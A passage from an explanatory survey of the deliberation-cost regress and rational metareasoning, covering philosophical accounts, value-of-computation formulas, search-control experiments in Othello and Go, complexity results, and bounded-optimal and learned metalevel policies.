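4. So the best way of deliberating can lead to an action that is not the best one available.

This removes Knight's paradox, because "rational" and "irrational" now apply to different things. It was rational to look for a room by satisficing and irrational to book that particular room.

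Thorstad adds that philosophers should attend at least as much to how people decide as to what they do. In one example, a mother is so busy working out how to pay for food, schooling and electricity that she borrows more than she can repay, and her family is evicted. Some egalitarians think that society owes help to people who suffer from bad luck, but not from their own irrational choices. They will refuse to help her if they look only at the loan, but if they look at how she divided her attention, they will find that she did it rationally and is owed a home. Thorstad also thinks that her family can blame her for the loan, which is more doubtful, since many people would say that she did all anyone could expect.

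Level separation means that an agent doesn't have to solve the whole regress at once. Choosing a room is one problem, choosing how to look for a room is another, and each has its own answer. The best option at the twelfth level is probably to do nothing, since deliberating there would take a lot of effort and be unreliable. The agent can solve the lower problems without solving this one first.

Thorstad also doubts that people face a twelfth problem. In this theory, agents face a problem only if it gives them options that they can take as rational agents. People can choose a hotel, choose how to look for one and perhaps choose how much care to take over that. At higher levels, they either can't respond to the relevant considerations or respond through automatic processes that hardly count as choices. So on many views they face only the first few levels, although Thorstad allows for a Bayesian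 view on which they face all of them. People also don't need an elaborate theory to handle the levels they do face, since a feeling that an answer is wrong may be enough to make them think again.

A critic could object that the separate verdicts do not tell an agent what to do. The hotel guest should book the better room but should also use a method that won't find it, and the guest cannot do both. Thorstad can reply that the verdicts are assessments rather than instructions. This reply is consistent, but an agent that wants to know whether to stop deliberating now still has to find out which option is best, which takes time and effort.

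### Standards and calculations

Smith (1991), in *Deciding How to Decide*, asked whether there is a regress problem at all. If a rational choice requires an agent to first decide rationally how to decide, the regress starts immediately. If it only requires a good way of deciding, there may be no regress, because an agent can decide well without having thought about how to do it. Similarly, most people speak their native language grammatically without working through its rules, which they couldn't state.

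Lin discusses internalist and externalist standards for when it is rational to stop deliberating. On an internalist standard, the answer depends only on things like the agent's beliefs and preferences. An externalist standard can also use facts the agent doesn't know, such as how well a habit works in its surroundings. Lin connects the problem with Bayesian theory and the theory of adaptive rationality. Bayesian theory leans internalist, since it mainly requires an agent's beliefs and preferences to be coherent. The theory of adaptive rationality leans externalist, since it defends simple rules that work well in the environments where people use them.

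Lin also recalls an older regress, in which every belief needs another belief to justify it. Infinitists accept an endless chain of justifications, as long as nobody has to recite it. Foundationalists think that some beliefs need no further support, and coherentists think that beliefs justify one another by fitting together. Each position has a counterpart for decisions. In the coherentist version, for example, it is rational to stop deliberating when an agent's views about how to decide agree at every level.

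Agreement between levels does not guarantee a good decision, though. Harris (2021), in *Normative Uncertainty and Information Value*, describes a rule that always favours the worst possible result. If someone uses it to choose actions, rules for choosing actions, and so on upward, it selects itself every time. The regress ends in agreement, but the decision is terrible, so an internalist needs some further requirement to exclude such rules.

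Weatherson gives an externalist answer. A shopper called David takes the nearest undamaged can of chickpeas, but checks the date on the milk and opens the egg carton to look for cracks. Another can is probably slightly better, but finding it would take more effort than the improvement is worth. David has never worked this out. Weatherson counts him as rational anyway, because he shops as he would have if he had spent an afternoon planning how carefully to shop, and he saves the time that planning would have taken.

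Conlisk writes P for the original problem and F(P) for the problem that also includes the cost of solving P. Weatherson claims that a rational agent's conduct has to match the best solution to F(P), but that the agent doesn't have to compute this solution or even know that it is following it. He intends this as a reply to writers who use the regress to dismiss deliberation costs in a sentence or two. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015), for instance, objects that an agent which reasons about the cost of choosing a policy has simply taken on another problem for a perfectly rational agent. The objection holds if the agent has to solve F(P), but not if F(P) is only the standard for judging what the agent does.

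Weatherson uses a joke of Conlisk's to address why a model should include the cost of thinking once, rather than twice or never. In the joke, Martian economists assume that every agent has complete information but limited computing power. If somebody suggested adding limited information, the Martians could object that this starts a regress, since an agent may also lack information about how best to act on limited information. Human economists would reply that the agent should maximize expected utility given what it actually believes, whether or not it knows exactly what it believes. Weatherson recommends the same attitude to limited computing power.

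The comparison is clever but imperfect, because working out how to use limited computing power uses up some of that power, while no information is used up in working out how to act on limited information. The comparison supports Weatherson only if the agent doesn't have to work anything out, which was the point in dispute.

Weatherson makes a better argument in a discussion of rule-following that goes back to Wittgenstein. A finite creature can't consult another rule before following each rule, so it must follow some rules directly. This is close to Ryle's point, but Weatherson adds a test for good rules. The agent's habits must track the right answer non-accidentally, so an agent that stops deliberating at the right time by luck fails the test.

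### How much of the regress remains

If the agent does not have to calculate the standard it is judged by, the endless series of tasks disappears, along with its cost. There may still be no best way of deciding, and someone still has to specify which ways of deciding the agent could have used. Suppose again that the check in the π bet costs 1 or 9 with equal probability, and that it costs 0.5 to find out which.

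| What the agent does | Average payoff after costs |
|---|---|
| Always runs the check | 9 |
| Never runs it | 10 |
| Pays to find out the cost, then decides | 11 |
| Runs it exactly when it costs 1, without paying to find out | 11.5 |

If the standard includes the last row, the agent that spends 0.5 has failed, even though it may have no way of learning the cost without spending anything. If the standard leaves out that row, spending 0.5 is the best the agent can do. An externalist has to choose between these standards, and the choice depends on facts about the agent's abilities. For example, one shopper can see at a glance that a can is dented, while another has to spend time finding out.

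Icard separates three uses for such a theory: designing agents, assessing them and helping them to deliberate. For assessment, the distinction between standard and calculation removes nearly all of the regress, because an observer can judge David's shopping without David having to judge it. A designer still has to find a good rule, but the agent need not be able to justify it. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of a philosophy department choosing its PhD students, where the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating.

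An agent in the middle of a decision gets less help from being told to do whatever the best rule would do. That is like telling the person in Icard's maze to walk straight to the exit. *Metanormative regress* (2024) discusses a version of this problem for people who are unsure about basic principles of right action and about how to act when unsure. It argues that the regress forces us to accept at least one principle that applies to everybody.

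Harris tries to give the agent advice it can use, which is "when forced, do your best". Every decision is forced, because at each moment the agent must either act or keep deliberating, and deliberating further also has consequences. Someone whose saucepan is on fire can't postpone the decision while working out how to make it. The agent should therefore choose using whatever thinking it has done so far, at whatever level it has reached. A person who doubts this advice can ask for a reason to follow it, and then for a reason to accept that reason. Harris admits that the proposal has nothing useful to offer against this new regress, and thinks that rival proposals don't either.

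## Calculating the value of a computation

Harris tells people to decide with whatever thinking they have done so far, which leaves open whether to think longer first. Since the 1960s, statisticians and computer scientists have tried to answer that question by calculating the value of a computation, which is the expected improvement in the final choice from running it, minus its cost. An agent that knew this value for every computation it could run would keep running the most valuable one, and would act once none had a positive value.

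### From buying information to paying for thought

In 1966 Ronald Howard published a theory of how much a decision maker should pay for a piece of information. A survey, for example, is worth money to an oil company only if some result would make the company drill elsewhere. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, and raises it if the information might change the choice.

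The result of a computation, unlike that of a survey, already follows from what the agent knows, so computing it is worthless to Savage's perfectly logical agent. Howard's theory applies to thinking only if an agent can be unsure about such results, as in the π bet.

J. E. Matheson used Howard's theory in 1968 to put a value on analysis and computation. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) recount in *Selecting Computations* that Good independently proposed using the idea to control chess search that same year. Good later used the term "Type II rationality" for finding the best way to deliberate before acting.

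Computer scientists began to build programs on this idea in the 1980s. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) defined the expected value of computation and applied it to medical decisions. The program it described refined a probability and had to decide when to stop and act. For example, a treatment might be worth giving if the probability of an illness is above 20 per cent. If the program has already established that the probability lies between 30 and 70 per cent, a more exact figure cannot change the decision, so computing it has no value. If the range were 10 to 70 per cent, more computing might be worthwhile, because the probability could turn out to be below 20 per cent.

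Horvitz and colleagues subtract the cost of computing from the gain only when the two are separable and additive. This condition can fail in a medical emergency, because a delay may harm a sick patient much more than a healthy one.

In the same year, Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, treated each step of a game program's search as a decision, just as a move on the board is. They valued each step by how much it could be expected to improve the move.

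### The formula and Fredkin's paradox

For a single computation c, after which the agent acts, the formula is

value of c = E[max U(a | result of c)] − max U(a) − cost of c

where U(a) is the expected value of action a on the agent's present beliefs, U(a | result of c) is its expected value once the result is in, and E averages over the possible results. The first term is the expected value of the best action after the computation, and the second is the value of the action that looks best now.

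In the π bet, where the risky option pays 18 or 0, the value of the check is 14 − 10 − 1 = 3. This number changes with the payoff of the safe option:

| Safe option pays | Best action now | Average after the check | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9.5 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 9 | 11.5 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 13.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 14 | 3 |
| 15 | 15 | 16.5 | 0.5 |
| 17 | 17 | 17.5 | −0.5 |

The check is most valuable when the two options look equally good, so it seems that an agent should deliberate most over close choices. The physicist Edward Fredkin found this habit paradoxical. The closer two options are, the harder it is to choose between them and the less the choice matters, so an agent may spend the most time on its least important decisions.

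But two options can look equal either because the agent doesn't know which is much better or because they differ very little. In the row where the safe option pays 9, the agent expects the same payoff from both, but one is actually better by 9, and the check will reveal which. If the risky option were instead worth either 8.8 or 9.2, the two would still look equal, but the check would raise the average payoff by only 0.1 and cost 1, so the agent should pick either option without checking.

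An agent falls into Fredkin's trap if it insists on being confident about which option is better. Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many noisy simulations and is worth half as much. An agent that follows the formula stops when the remaining plausible differences are too small to justify another simulation, even if it doesn't know which option is better.

### Choosing a series of computations

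Agents can usually run many computations, and the result of one affects which to run next. Hay and colleagues therefore treat the selection of computations as a Markov decision process, a standard model of a series of choices with partly random results. The states are the agent's possible beliefs, given the results so far. In each state, the agent either runs a computation, which deducts a fixed amount from its payoff and leads to a new state, or stops and receives the expected value of the action that then looks best. A metalevel policy is a rule for making this choice in every state, including which computation to run. The best policy has the highest expected payoff after all deductions.

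In a variant of the π bet, the risky option depends on two hidden bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. It pays 18 if the bits match and 0 if they differ, while the safe option still pays 10. Learning each bit costs 1. Working backwards from the states in which nothing remains to compute gives the best policy.

| What the agent knows | Payoff from stopping | Payoff from learning another bit |
|---|---|---|
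| Both bits, which match | 18 | – |
| Both bits, which differ | 10 | – |
| One bit | 10 | 14 − 1 = 13 |
| Neither bit | 10 | 13 − 1 = 12 |

An agent that knows neither bit should therefore learn both, for a net gain of 2.

Hay and colleagues prove that the average number of computations under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. Here, perfect information would raise the expected payoff from 10 to 14 and each computation costs 1, so the average cannot exceed four, and the agent runs two.

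The limit holds only on average, so individual decisions can exceed it. In one example, an agent chooses between an option with an even chance of success and an option that succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, and it can simulate the second option with little computation. Whenever it has seen equal numbers of successes and failures, the evidence cancels out and its beliefs are the same as when it began. If simulating was worthwhile then, it still is, because the computation already done cannot be recovered. This can happen any number of times, so an agent with the best policy will occasionally deliberate for longer than the decision was worth, though it will eventually stop with probability 1.

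The fixed cost is a simplification, because the world can change while an agent thinks. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Christopher Lin, 2015) gives the example of a Mars rover that plans its route as a sandstorm approaches. In the paper's model, a state includes the rover's surroundings and its progress in planning. The value of computation is the difference in long-term value between planning for one more step and following the current plan, so it accounts for the danger from the storm.

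### How the myopic estimate fails

Working backwards through every state is seldom practical, so most programs use a myopic estimate of a computation's value, which assumes that the agent will act right after the computation. Russell and Wefald call this the single-step assumption.

In the two-bit problem, learning one bit does not change the odds of a match. If the agent learns that the first bit is 1, the second is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky option is still worth 9 and the agent still prefers the safe 10. The myopic estimate for each bit is therefore 10 − 10 − 1 = −1. An agent that relies on these estimates takes the safe option and misses the net gain of 2 from computing both bits. If it already knew one bit, its estimate for the other would be 3, and it would compute that bit.

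*Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) gives a more realistic example, in which an emergency manager has to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado and can run slow, noisy simulations of the damage to each one. Failing to evacuate a city that is then hit would be so harmful that one reassuring simulation would not change the manager's mind, although two or more might, so the myopic rule never runs the first. The rule works well when each computation helps less than the one before, which is not true here or in the two-bit problem.

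Hay and colleagues prove that the myopic rule may stop too early but never too late, because whenever it runs some computation, the best policy does too. They also prove that stopping is right if the myopic rule would stop in the current state and in every state that further computations could lead to. The two-bit problem does not meet this condition, because the rule would continue after learning one bit.

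Russell and Wefald showed that the single-step assumption is "untenable in general", but it remains common. According to *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024), most recent work uses greedy or other approximate solutions, or keeps to small problems. Christopher Lin defends the assumption for planning on the grounds that the agent re-estimates the value of computation at every step, so it can still think later. The chance to think later helps a rover with a long journey ahead, but not an agent that makes one irreversible choice.

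### Looking further ahead, and what it costs

The obvious fix is to value groups of computations as well as single ones. Counting the two bits as one computation with a cost of 2 gives the right answer. But 20 possible computations form more than a million groups, and this method leaves out the options of stopping halfway or using one result to choose the next computation. Solving the full decision process includes these options but requires even more computation. If each of 20 computations has two possible results, each can be in one of three conditions (not yet run, or run with either result), so the process has about 3.5 billion states.

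Hay and colleagues propose the blinkered policy, a fix that requires less computation. It accounts for any number of further computations, provided they all concern the same action. Both bits concern the risky option, so an agent following this policy learns them. The policy divides the problem into a separate one for each action, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of actions.

The blinkered policy still fails when the agent needs to examine two actions together. Suppose A is worth 6 or 14 and B is worth 2 or 9, each with equal chance, so they average 10 and 5.5. Learning only A's value never changes the choice, since even 6 is more than 5.5, and neither does learning only B's, since 9 is less than 10. But if A turns out to be worth 6 and B worth 9, which happens a quarter of the time, switching to B gains 3. If each computation costs 0.25, the agent should examine A, and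 then B if A is bad, for a net gain of 0.375, but the blinkered policy examines neither. Callaway and colleagues add that the policy cannot be used directly for planning and scales worse than the myopic rule.

In a simulated choice among 25 options, where each simulation subtracted an amount c from the payoff, the blinkered policy did better than every other rule that Hay and colleagues tried. Lowering c eventually stopped helping the myopic rule, because the rule quickly reached a position where no single simulation could change its choice. But the blinkered policy takes longer to work out when c is small. For a choice between a known option and one that either succeeds or fails at an unknown rate, with payoffs between 0 and 1, the best policy runs at most 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, which is 22 if c is 0.01 and 247 if c is 0.001. The time needed to work out the policy grows with the square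 of 1/c, so dividing c by ten makes this take about a hundred times longer. Hay and colleagues recommend the calculation when c is large and for critical decisions.

Hay and colleagues show that an agent cannot always choose the best computation by scoring each one separately and running the one with the highest score. This simpler method does work for some bandit problems, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. In Hay and colleagues' counterexample, one option is worth −1.5 or 1.5, a second is worth 0.25 or 1.75, and finding out either value costs 0.2. If the agent has no other good option, it should examine the first. If it also has a third option known to be worth 1, it should examine the second, even though the first two options have not changed.

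Upper and lower limits on a computation's value are easier to calculate than the value itself. Callaway and colleagues use the myopic value as the lower limit and the value of perfect information as the upper one, both before costs. These limits hold as long as more computing never makes decisions worse on average. If perfect information is worth less than the cost of one computation, the agent should act. If the myopic value is more than that cost, it should compute. In the two-bit problem, the limits are 0 and 4 and the first bit costs 1, so neither test settles whether to compute. Callaway and colleagues train a program to weigh the two limits.

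### Experiments with game programs

Game programs are a natural test because they can spend almost any amount of time examining possible continuations before they move. The usual benchmark is alpha-beta search, which looks ahead a fixed number of moves and skips only the continuations that provably cannot affect the choice. Russell and Wefald's Othello program, MGSS*, instead estimates which positions are most worth examining next. It soundly beat an alpha-beta program that judged positions in the same way, while examining significantly fewer of them.

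To value a search step, the program considers how the result might change its move. Let α be the estimated value of the best move so far. Examining a rival move helps if it raises the estimate for the rival above α, and the expected benefit is

∫ p(x)(x − α) dx, for x from α upwards

where p(x) is the probability density of the rival's new estimate. For example, if the best move has an estimate of 10 and the rival's will change from 8 to either 4 or 12, the benefit is half of 2, or 1. If the rival's estimate can only change to 7 or 9, the benefit is zero and the program can ignore it. A similar calculation covers steps that might lower the estimate for the best move.

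The original program examined all the replies to a move at once. Russell (1990) improved it in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* by considering one reply at a time. The new version, MGSS2, could drop a bad move after finding a single strong reply. MGSS2 played two short matches against alpha-beta.

| Alpha-beta's search depth | Wins for MGSS2 | Wins for alpha-beta | Positions examined by MGSS2 | Positions examined by alpha-beta |
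|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 9,280 | 44,866 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 76,371 | 4,640,323 |

At depth 6, alpha-beta examined about 61 times as many positions as MGSS2 and still lost. Eight games are too few to say how much stronger MGSS2 was, and Russell had set its cost of time so that it would play at least as well as alpha-beta. But the difference in positions examined is much too large to dismiss for that reason.

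Hay and colleagues ran larger experiments with Go on a small, nine-by-nine board. Their opponent was a version of the program Pachi that used UCT, which decides which continuations to simulate using a method from the theory of bandit problems. A gambler loses money on a bad slot machine, so a good bandit method avoids machines that seem to pay badly. Simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one and may help rule the move out, so UCT simulates unpromising moves too rarely. Bandit methods also have no rule for when to stop simulating and act.

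The modified program used estimates of the value of information to choose which first move to simulate, and used UCT for the rest of each simulated game. It stopped when the estimated value of another simulation fell below a fixed threshold, and saved the unused simulations for later turns. With 10,000 simulations per turn, it won 64 per cent of 1,000 games. With fewer simulations, the advantage was smaller because stopping early led to poor moves. The advantage was also smaller with many more simulations, because saving some for later turns helped little.

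Sezener's thesis, *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018), criticises this approach for treating the value of each first move as fixed. In a game, that value depends on how well the player plays afterwards, which depends on how much more the player thinks. A chess player who is short of time might avoid a complicated move that would be excellent with another hour on the clock. Sezener therefore defines a static value for each action, which assumes that the agent will do no more computing, and a dynamic value, which assumes that it can do an unlimited amount. When all programs had the same number of simulations, search programs based on these values did better than the alternatives, or about as well as the best of them, on artificial decision trees and the puzzle peg solitaire.

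### The cost that the formula leaves out

These experiments measure effort in positions or simulations, which leaves out the time the programs spend choosing among them. Frank's *Rational partial state-graph search* makes this point about MGSS*, which did much better than alpha-beta for a given number of positions but not necessarily for a given amount of time. Its running time also grew faster than the number of positions it examined. MGSS2 would have saved no time over alpha-beta at depth 2 if it took about five times as long per position, or at depth 6 if it took 61 times as long.

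The formula has the same omission. Its last term is the cost of running the computation c, but no term covers the work of listing c's possible results, finding the best action after each and taking the average. The agent has to do this work for every computation it considers, including those it rejects. In the π bet, the formula gives the check a value of 3 however much work the evaluation takes. If the agent has to evaluate 20 possible checks to find the useful one, and each evaluation costs 0.2, it spends 4 on evaluation and 1 on the check. It ends up with 9, less than the safe 10 it could have taken without thinking.

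Adding a term for the resources that evaluation uses would only restart the regress. The psychologist Gary Klein raised this objection in *The Fiction of Optimization* (2001) against the idea that people can optimize their own effort. Christopher Lin finds the same regress in engineering, and adds that setting up the exact metareasoning problem may require running the planner to the end, which would already solve the problem the agent was trying to save time on.

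Programs avoid this problem by approximating the formula. Russell found the full expression for Othello hard to evaluate during a game, so MGSS2 looked up parts of it in precomputed tables and approximated the rest. Sezener compares this to training a neural network, where many rough adjustments often achieve more than a few exact ones that take much longer to calculate. On this view, a little metareasoning may work better than none, and perfect metareasoning may well be worse than both.

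Good's own proposal for chess was also rough. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* calls it simple and nearly practical but far from optimal, and points out that an agent committed to Type II rationality would struggle to justify using it. If such an agent has only one decision to make, it must find the best way to deliberate about it, however much computation the search takes. A designer can more easily justify a rough rule for an agent that will make thousands of similar decisions, because the agent can reuse the rule each time.

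## Keeping the cost of metareasoning small

Using a rough rule to choose computations makes sense only if exact metareasoning takes too much work. Results from complexity theory, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size, suggest that it often does.

### How hard the exact problem is

In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (2003), Conitzer and Sandholm analysed three problems that most metareasoning systems have to handle in some form. In complexity theory, a method counts as fast if its running time is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is in the class NP if a fast method can check a proposed solution. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. NP-hard problems are at least as hard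 as these. PSPACE-hard problems are at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, which includes every problem in NP.

One of the three problems is how to divide computing time among several tasks. A newspaper company gets its orders at midnight and has until 5 a.m. to plan delivery routes in three cities. It uses an anytime algorithm, which can stop at any moment and gives better answers the longer it runs, and it knows exactly how much each hour of computing would save in each city. With five hours, it should spend three on the first city and two on the second, for a saving of 2.5. With six hours, it should instead spend all six on the third city and none on the first two, for a saving of 4.

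Finding the best division is NP-complete, even though nothing is uncertain. The problem becomes easy if each extra minute spent on a city helps less than the one before, because the company can then give each minute to the city where it helps most. But Conitzer and Sandholm point out that many algorithms have a set-up phase that brings no improvement, and that others get stuck and improve again only after switching to a different method.

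Small cases of an NP-complete problem can still be easy to solve. If the newspaper company measures time in whole minutes, it can build a table of the best saving for each total time, bringing in the cities one by one. This takes fewer than 100,000 additions, which a computer can do in well under a second. NP-completeness means only that no method is fast in every case, unless every problem in NP has a fast method.

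An agent must also decide which options to examine before choosing one. Suppose a robot can dig for gold, silver or copper, each at a different site, or not dig, which is worth 1. Gold is worth 5 but has a one in eight chance of being there. Silver is worth 3 and copper 2, each with an even chance. The robot has five units of time for testing. The silver test takes three and the others take two each. It should test for silver first. If it finds silver, finding copper would not change its choice, so it should use the remaining time to test for gold. If it finds no silver, it should test for copper. Working out just the best first test is NP-hard in general, even if the robot can test each option only once and every option is worth −1, 0 or 1.

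The hardest of the three problems is finding out what situation the agent is in. For example, a robot reaches a gap in the floor that could be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Climbing down a staircase is worth 2, jumping over a hole is worth 1 and walking away is worth nothing. A wrong guess destroys the robot, so it has to be certain before it does anything but walk away. It can check whether it is indoors, whether a dropped object hits the ground, and whether there is a way around the gap. If it has time for one test, it should check whether it is indoors, because neither of the others can make it certain on its own. If it has time for two, it should start by dropping an object and let the result determine the second test. This is worth 5/12 on average, against 1/3 for starting with either of the others. An agent that used a myopic estimate would start with the best single test, which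 is the wrong choice here. Problems of this kind are PSPACE-hard in general, and still NP-hard if each situation allows only one answer to every test.

Conitzer and Sandholm do not consider their results an argument against metareasoning. They recommend looking for approximations, easy special cases, and "meta-metareasoning algorithms" to control the metareasoning, which would add another level of reasoning.

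### Why planning looks easier

In 2015, Christopher Lin proved a theorem that sounds much more encouraging. It concerns an agent that has one planning program and must decide at each moment whether to plan for another step or follow its current plan. Making these decisions optimally is at most polynomially harder than running the planner. The proof constructs the metareasoning problem and solves it:

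1. Run the planner until it finishes, and record every state it passes through.
2. Pair each of these states with each situation the agent could be in.
3. Treat the pairs as the states of a new Markov decision process, in which the agent either plans for one more step or acts on its current plan.
4. Solve the new process with a standard method, which takes polynomial time in the number of pairs.

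This is compatible with the hardness results because Conitzer and Sandholm measure the running time of metareasoning against the length of the problem's description, while Lin measures it against the planner's running time. If the planner takes exponential time, the metareasoning can too without contradicting Lin's theorem.

Lin's agent also has a simpler choice to make because its planner's steps follow a fixed order. A planner that takes a million steps passes through about a million states. If an agent can instead run separate computations in any order, each additional computation doubles the number of sets of computations it could have completed. Lin's theorem also assumes that the agent knows in advance how each step will change its plan, whereas the two robots don't know what their tests will show.

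A problem that is only "polynomially harder" can still be far too hard to solve in practice. If an agent moves around a grid of 10,000 squares and its planner takes a million steps, the new decision process has ten billion states. Christopher Lin therefore calls optimal metareasoning "utterly impractical" and uses an approximation. The planner keeps an upper limit on each action's cost and lowers that limit as it plans. The approximation assumes that the next drop will be no larger than the last, and estimates whether a drop of that size would change the agent's choice. The computation needed for this estimate grows only in proportion to the number of actions.

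In tests on a windy grid, this method did better than every fixed amount of planning that Lin tried, even without being tuned to the costs of planning and moving. It did poorly on a grid where the wind blew the agent away from its goal while it planned. The agent had to plan whenever it reached an unfamiliar square, because it had no earlier falls to go by, and the wind then sometimes carried it to another unfamiliar square. The best policy there was to plan for one to three steps and then move. Lin's scores include the costs of planning and moving, but not the time the agent takes to choose between them.

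*Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* (2026) describes the search for optimal strategies as so demanding that a founder of rational metareasoning eventually gave it up. The alternatives leave the agent less to work out during a decision, often because someone has done the work beforehand.

### Leaving the search to the designer

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian judge whole programs instead of single decisions. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that can run on the same machine has a higher expected score in the same environment. In symbols, it is the program l that maximizes

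V(l, M, E)

where M is the machine, E is the set of environments the agent might face, and V is the average score. The score already reflects any time the program spends on metareasoning, so a program that thinks too long about how to think simply does worse.

This definition guarantees that a best program exists. A chess computer with eight megabytes of memory (about 67 million bits) can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must have the highest average score under tournament rules. But the definition doesn't identify that program, so the designer has to find it, and the agent only has to run it.

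Russell and Subramanian show how to do this for a machine that reads addresses on letters. The machine has several neural networks, and the slower ones are more accurate. It has to send each letter somewhere before the next one arrives, and it cannot predict when that will be. Suppose one network takes one second and is right half the time, another takes four seconds and is right 90 per cent of the time, and the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds. The fast network alone sorts 45 per cent of the letters correctly, and the slow one alone sorts 54 per cent. Running the fast one and then the slow one raises this to 65 per cent, because the machine can use the fast network's answer if the next letter arrives before the slow network finishes.

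With 40 networks there are about a trillion sequences, even if the designer considers only those ordered from least to most accurate. Russell and Subramanian's method builds the best sequence from shorter ones and needs roughly a million steps if the networks take between 1 and 40 seconds. In their simulation, the best sequence did about 7 per cent better than the best single network when letters arrived every ten seconds on average, with no extra hardware. The machine did no metareasoning while it sorted because the designer had already chosen the sequence.

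The designer may have to learn from examples how accurate each network is. Russell and Subramanian prove that small learning errors cause only small losses. If each learned network scores within 0.02 of the best one with the same running time, and the designer's estimate of each score is off by at most 0.01, the finished program scores within 0.04 of the best possible program.

Some of the regress remains, because the designer must still decide how long to search and by what method. But the designer can spread the cost of finding a rule over all the agent's decisions. For example, spending 4 on a rule for 1,000 π bets adds only 0.004 to the cost of each bet.

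### Learning the rule in advance

Finding the best program by hand works for a mail sorter, but most tasks don't have such a convenient structure. Callaway and colleagues instead train a metalevel policy on practice problems. The policy scores each computation as

w1 × myopic value + w2 × value of perfect information + w3 × value of perfect information about the relevant facts − w4 × cost

and runs the one with the highest score, or acts if no score is positive. The first three quantities leave out the cost of computing. The third measures what it would be worth to know everything that bears on the options the computation is about. In the tornado problem, for example, a simulation of one city bears only on whether to evacuate that city. The weights w1, w2 and w3 add up to 1, and w4 is at least 1, to allow for the cost of later computations.

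In the earlier problem with two hidden bits, an agent using the myopic rule never computed the first bit, because one bit alone could not change its choice. Suppose training has set w1 and w2 to a half, w3 to zero and w4 to 1. Perfect information is worth 4 and each bit costs 1, so the first bit scores 0 + 2 − 1 = 1 and the agent computes it. The second bit then scores 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, so the agent computes that too. Once it knows both bits, further computing has no value, so it acts.

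Training is quick because it only has to find the weights. Callaway and colleagues tested the learned policy on three kinds of problem. In the simplest, the agent can gather up to 29 pieces of evidence before predicting which of two outcomes will happen. The policy came within about 5 per cent of the best possible score at every cost of computing, and did 20 per cent better than the myopic rule on average. The other two problems were choosing among two to five options and planning a route through a branching tree of rewards. The table gives average scores after subtracting the cost of computing, with the planning scores divided by the height of the tree.

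| Policy | Choosing an option | Planning a route |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.6596 | Too slow to compute for large trees |
| Blinkered | 0.6559 | 0.368 |
| Learned | 0.6535 | 0.392 |
| Myopic | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Computing as much as possible | 0.20 | −1.740 |

On the smallest trees, where the best policy could be computed, the learned policy reached 98.4 per cent of the best policy's score. A general-purpose neural network trained to choose among options scored only 0.58, after more than five times as much practice. The learned policy's success seems to come mostly from the three measures of value, which left it very little to learn in training.

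These scores leave out the time needed to calculate the measures, but Callaway and colleagues include it in their tornado example. An emergency manager has 24 hours to run simulations and decide which cities to evacuate, out of either 10 or 30. The penalty is 1 for evacuating a city and 20 for failing to evacuate one that the tornado hits hard. The program took a few milliseconds to choose each simulation, but the researchers counted this as 3.6 seconds to be safe. If each simulation takes 15 minutes, the manager can run 96 without metareasoning and 95 with it. The benefit of choosing simulations better outweighed the loss of simulation time for every simulation length they tried and for both numbers of cities.

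They then tried unrealistically short simulations to see when metareasoning would stop being worthwhile. With 30 cities, 108 seconds in total and 3.5 seconds per simulation, the learned policy had time for only half as many simulations as a policy that divided them evenly among the cities, but it still made better decisions. It lost its advantage when choosing a simulation took much longer than running one.

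The tornado experiment doesn't count the computation used for training, which happens before the emergency. The method also requires an accurate model of what each computation might reveal, and the time needed to calculate the value of perfect information exactly grows exponentially with the number of unknown quantities. So the agent itself can spend little computation on metareasoning only if someone has already built a good model and either the problem is small enough for an exact calculation or a fast approximation is available.

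### Choosing from a short menu

An agent can also save effort by having fewer ways of thinking to choose from. Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *When Does Bounded-Optimal Metareasoning Favor Few Cognitive Systems?*, studied agents that choose among a limited set of systems, each doing a different amount of computing. The best number of systems depended on how much the environment varied and how much effort it took to choose among the systems, both for a single choice between two options and for planning over several steps.

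Suppose, for example, that a correct answer is worth 10 and a wrong one nothing. A fast system costs 1 and solves only easy problems, while a slow one costs 5 and solves all problems. An agent with both can use the fast system for easy problems and the slow one for hard problems, but it has to find out which kind it is facing.

| Share of hard problems | Fast system only | Slow system only | Both, before the cost of choosing | Most that choosing can cost |
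|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.5 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 4 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| 95% | −0.5 | 5 | 5.2 | 0.2 |

A second system adds little when nearly all the problems are alike, so even a small cost of choosing between systems outweighs its benefit. When the problems are mixed, having both is worthwhile unless choosing costs more than 2. A third system is likewise worth adding only if it improves the results by more than it adds to the cost of choosing.

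Milli and colleagues also found that when two systems are best, one is fast and makes more mistakes, while the other is slow and accurate. This resembles the psychological theory that people have a quick, automatic "System 1" and a slower, deliberate "System 2". In a later article, *A Rational Reinterpretation of Dual Process Theories*, they suggest that people may have two such systems because this is a good compromise between flexibility and the effort of choosing which system to use. They find a plausible range of conditions in which the best fast system does not deliberate.

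The menu reduces the computation the agent needs for each choice, but the systems on the menu still have to be selected. For a machine, the designer does this. For people, evolution and learning may have done it, although showing that a menu would be optimal does not show how people came to have it.

### Putting the cost of the machine into the payoff

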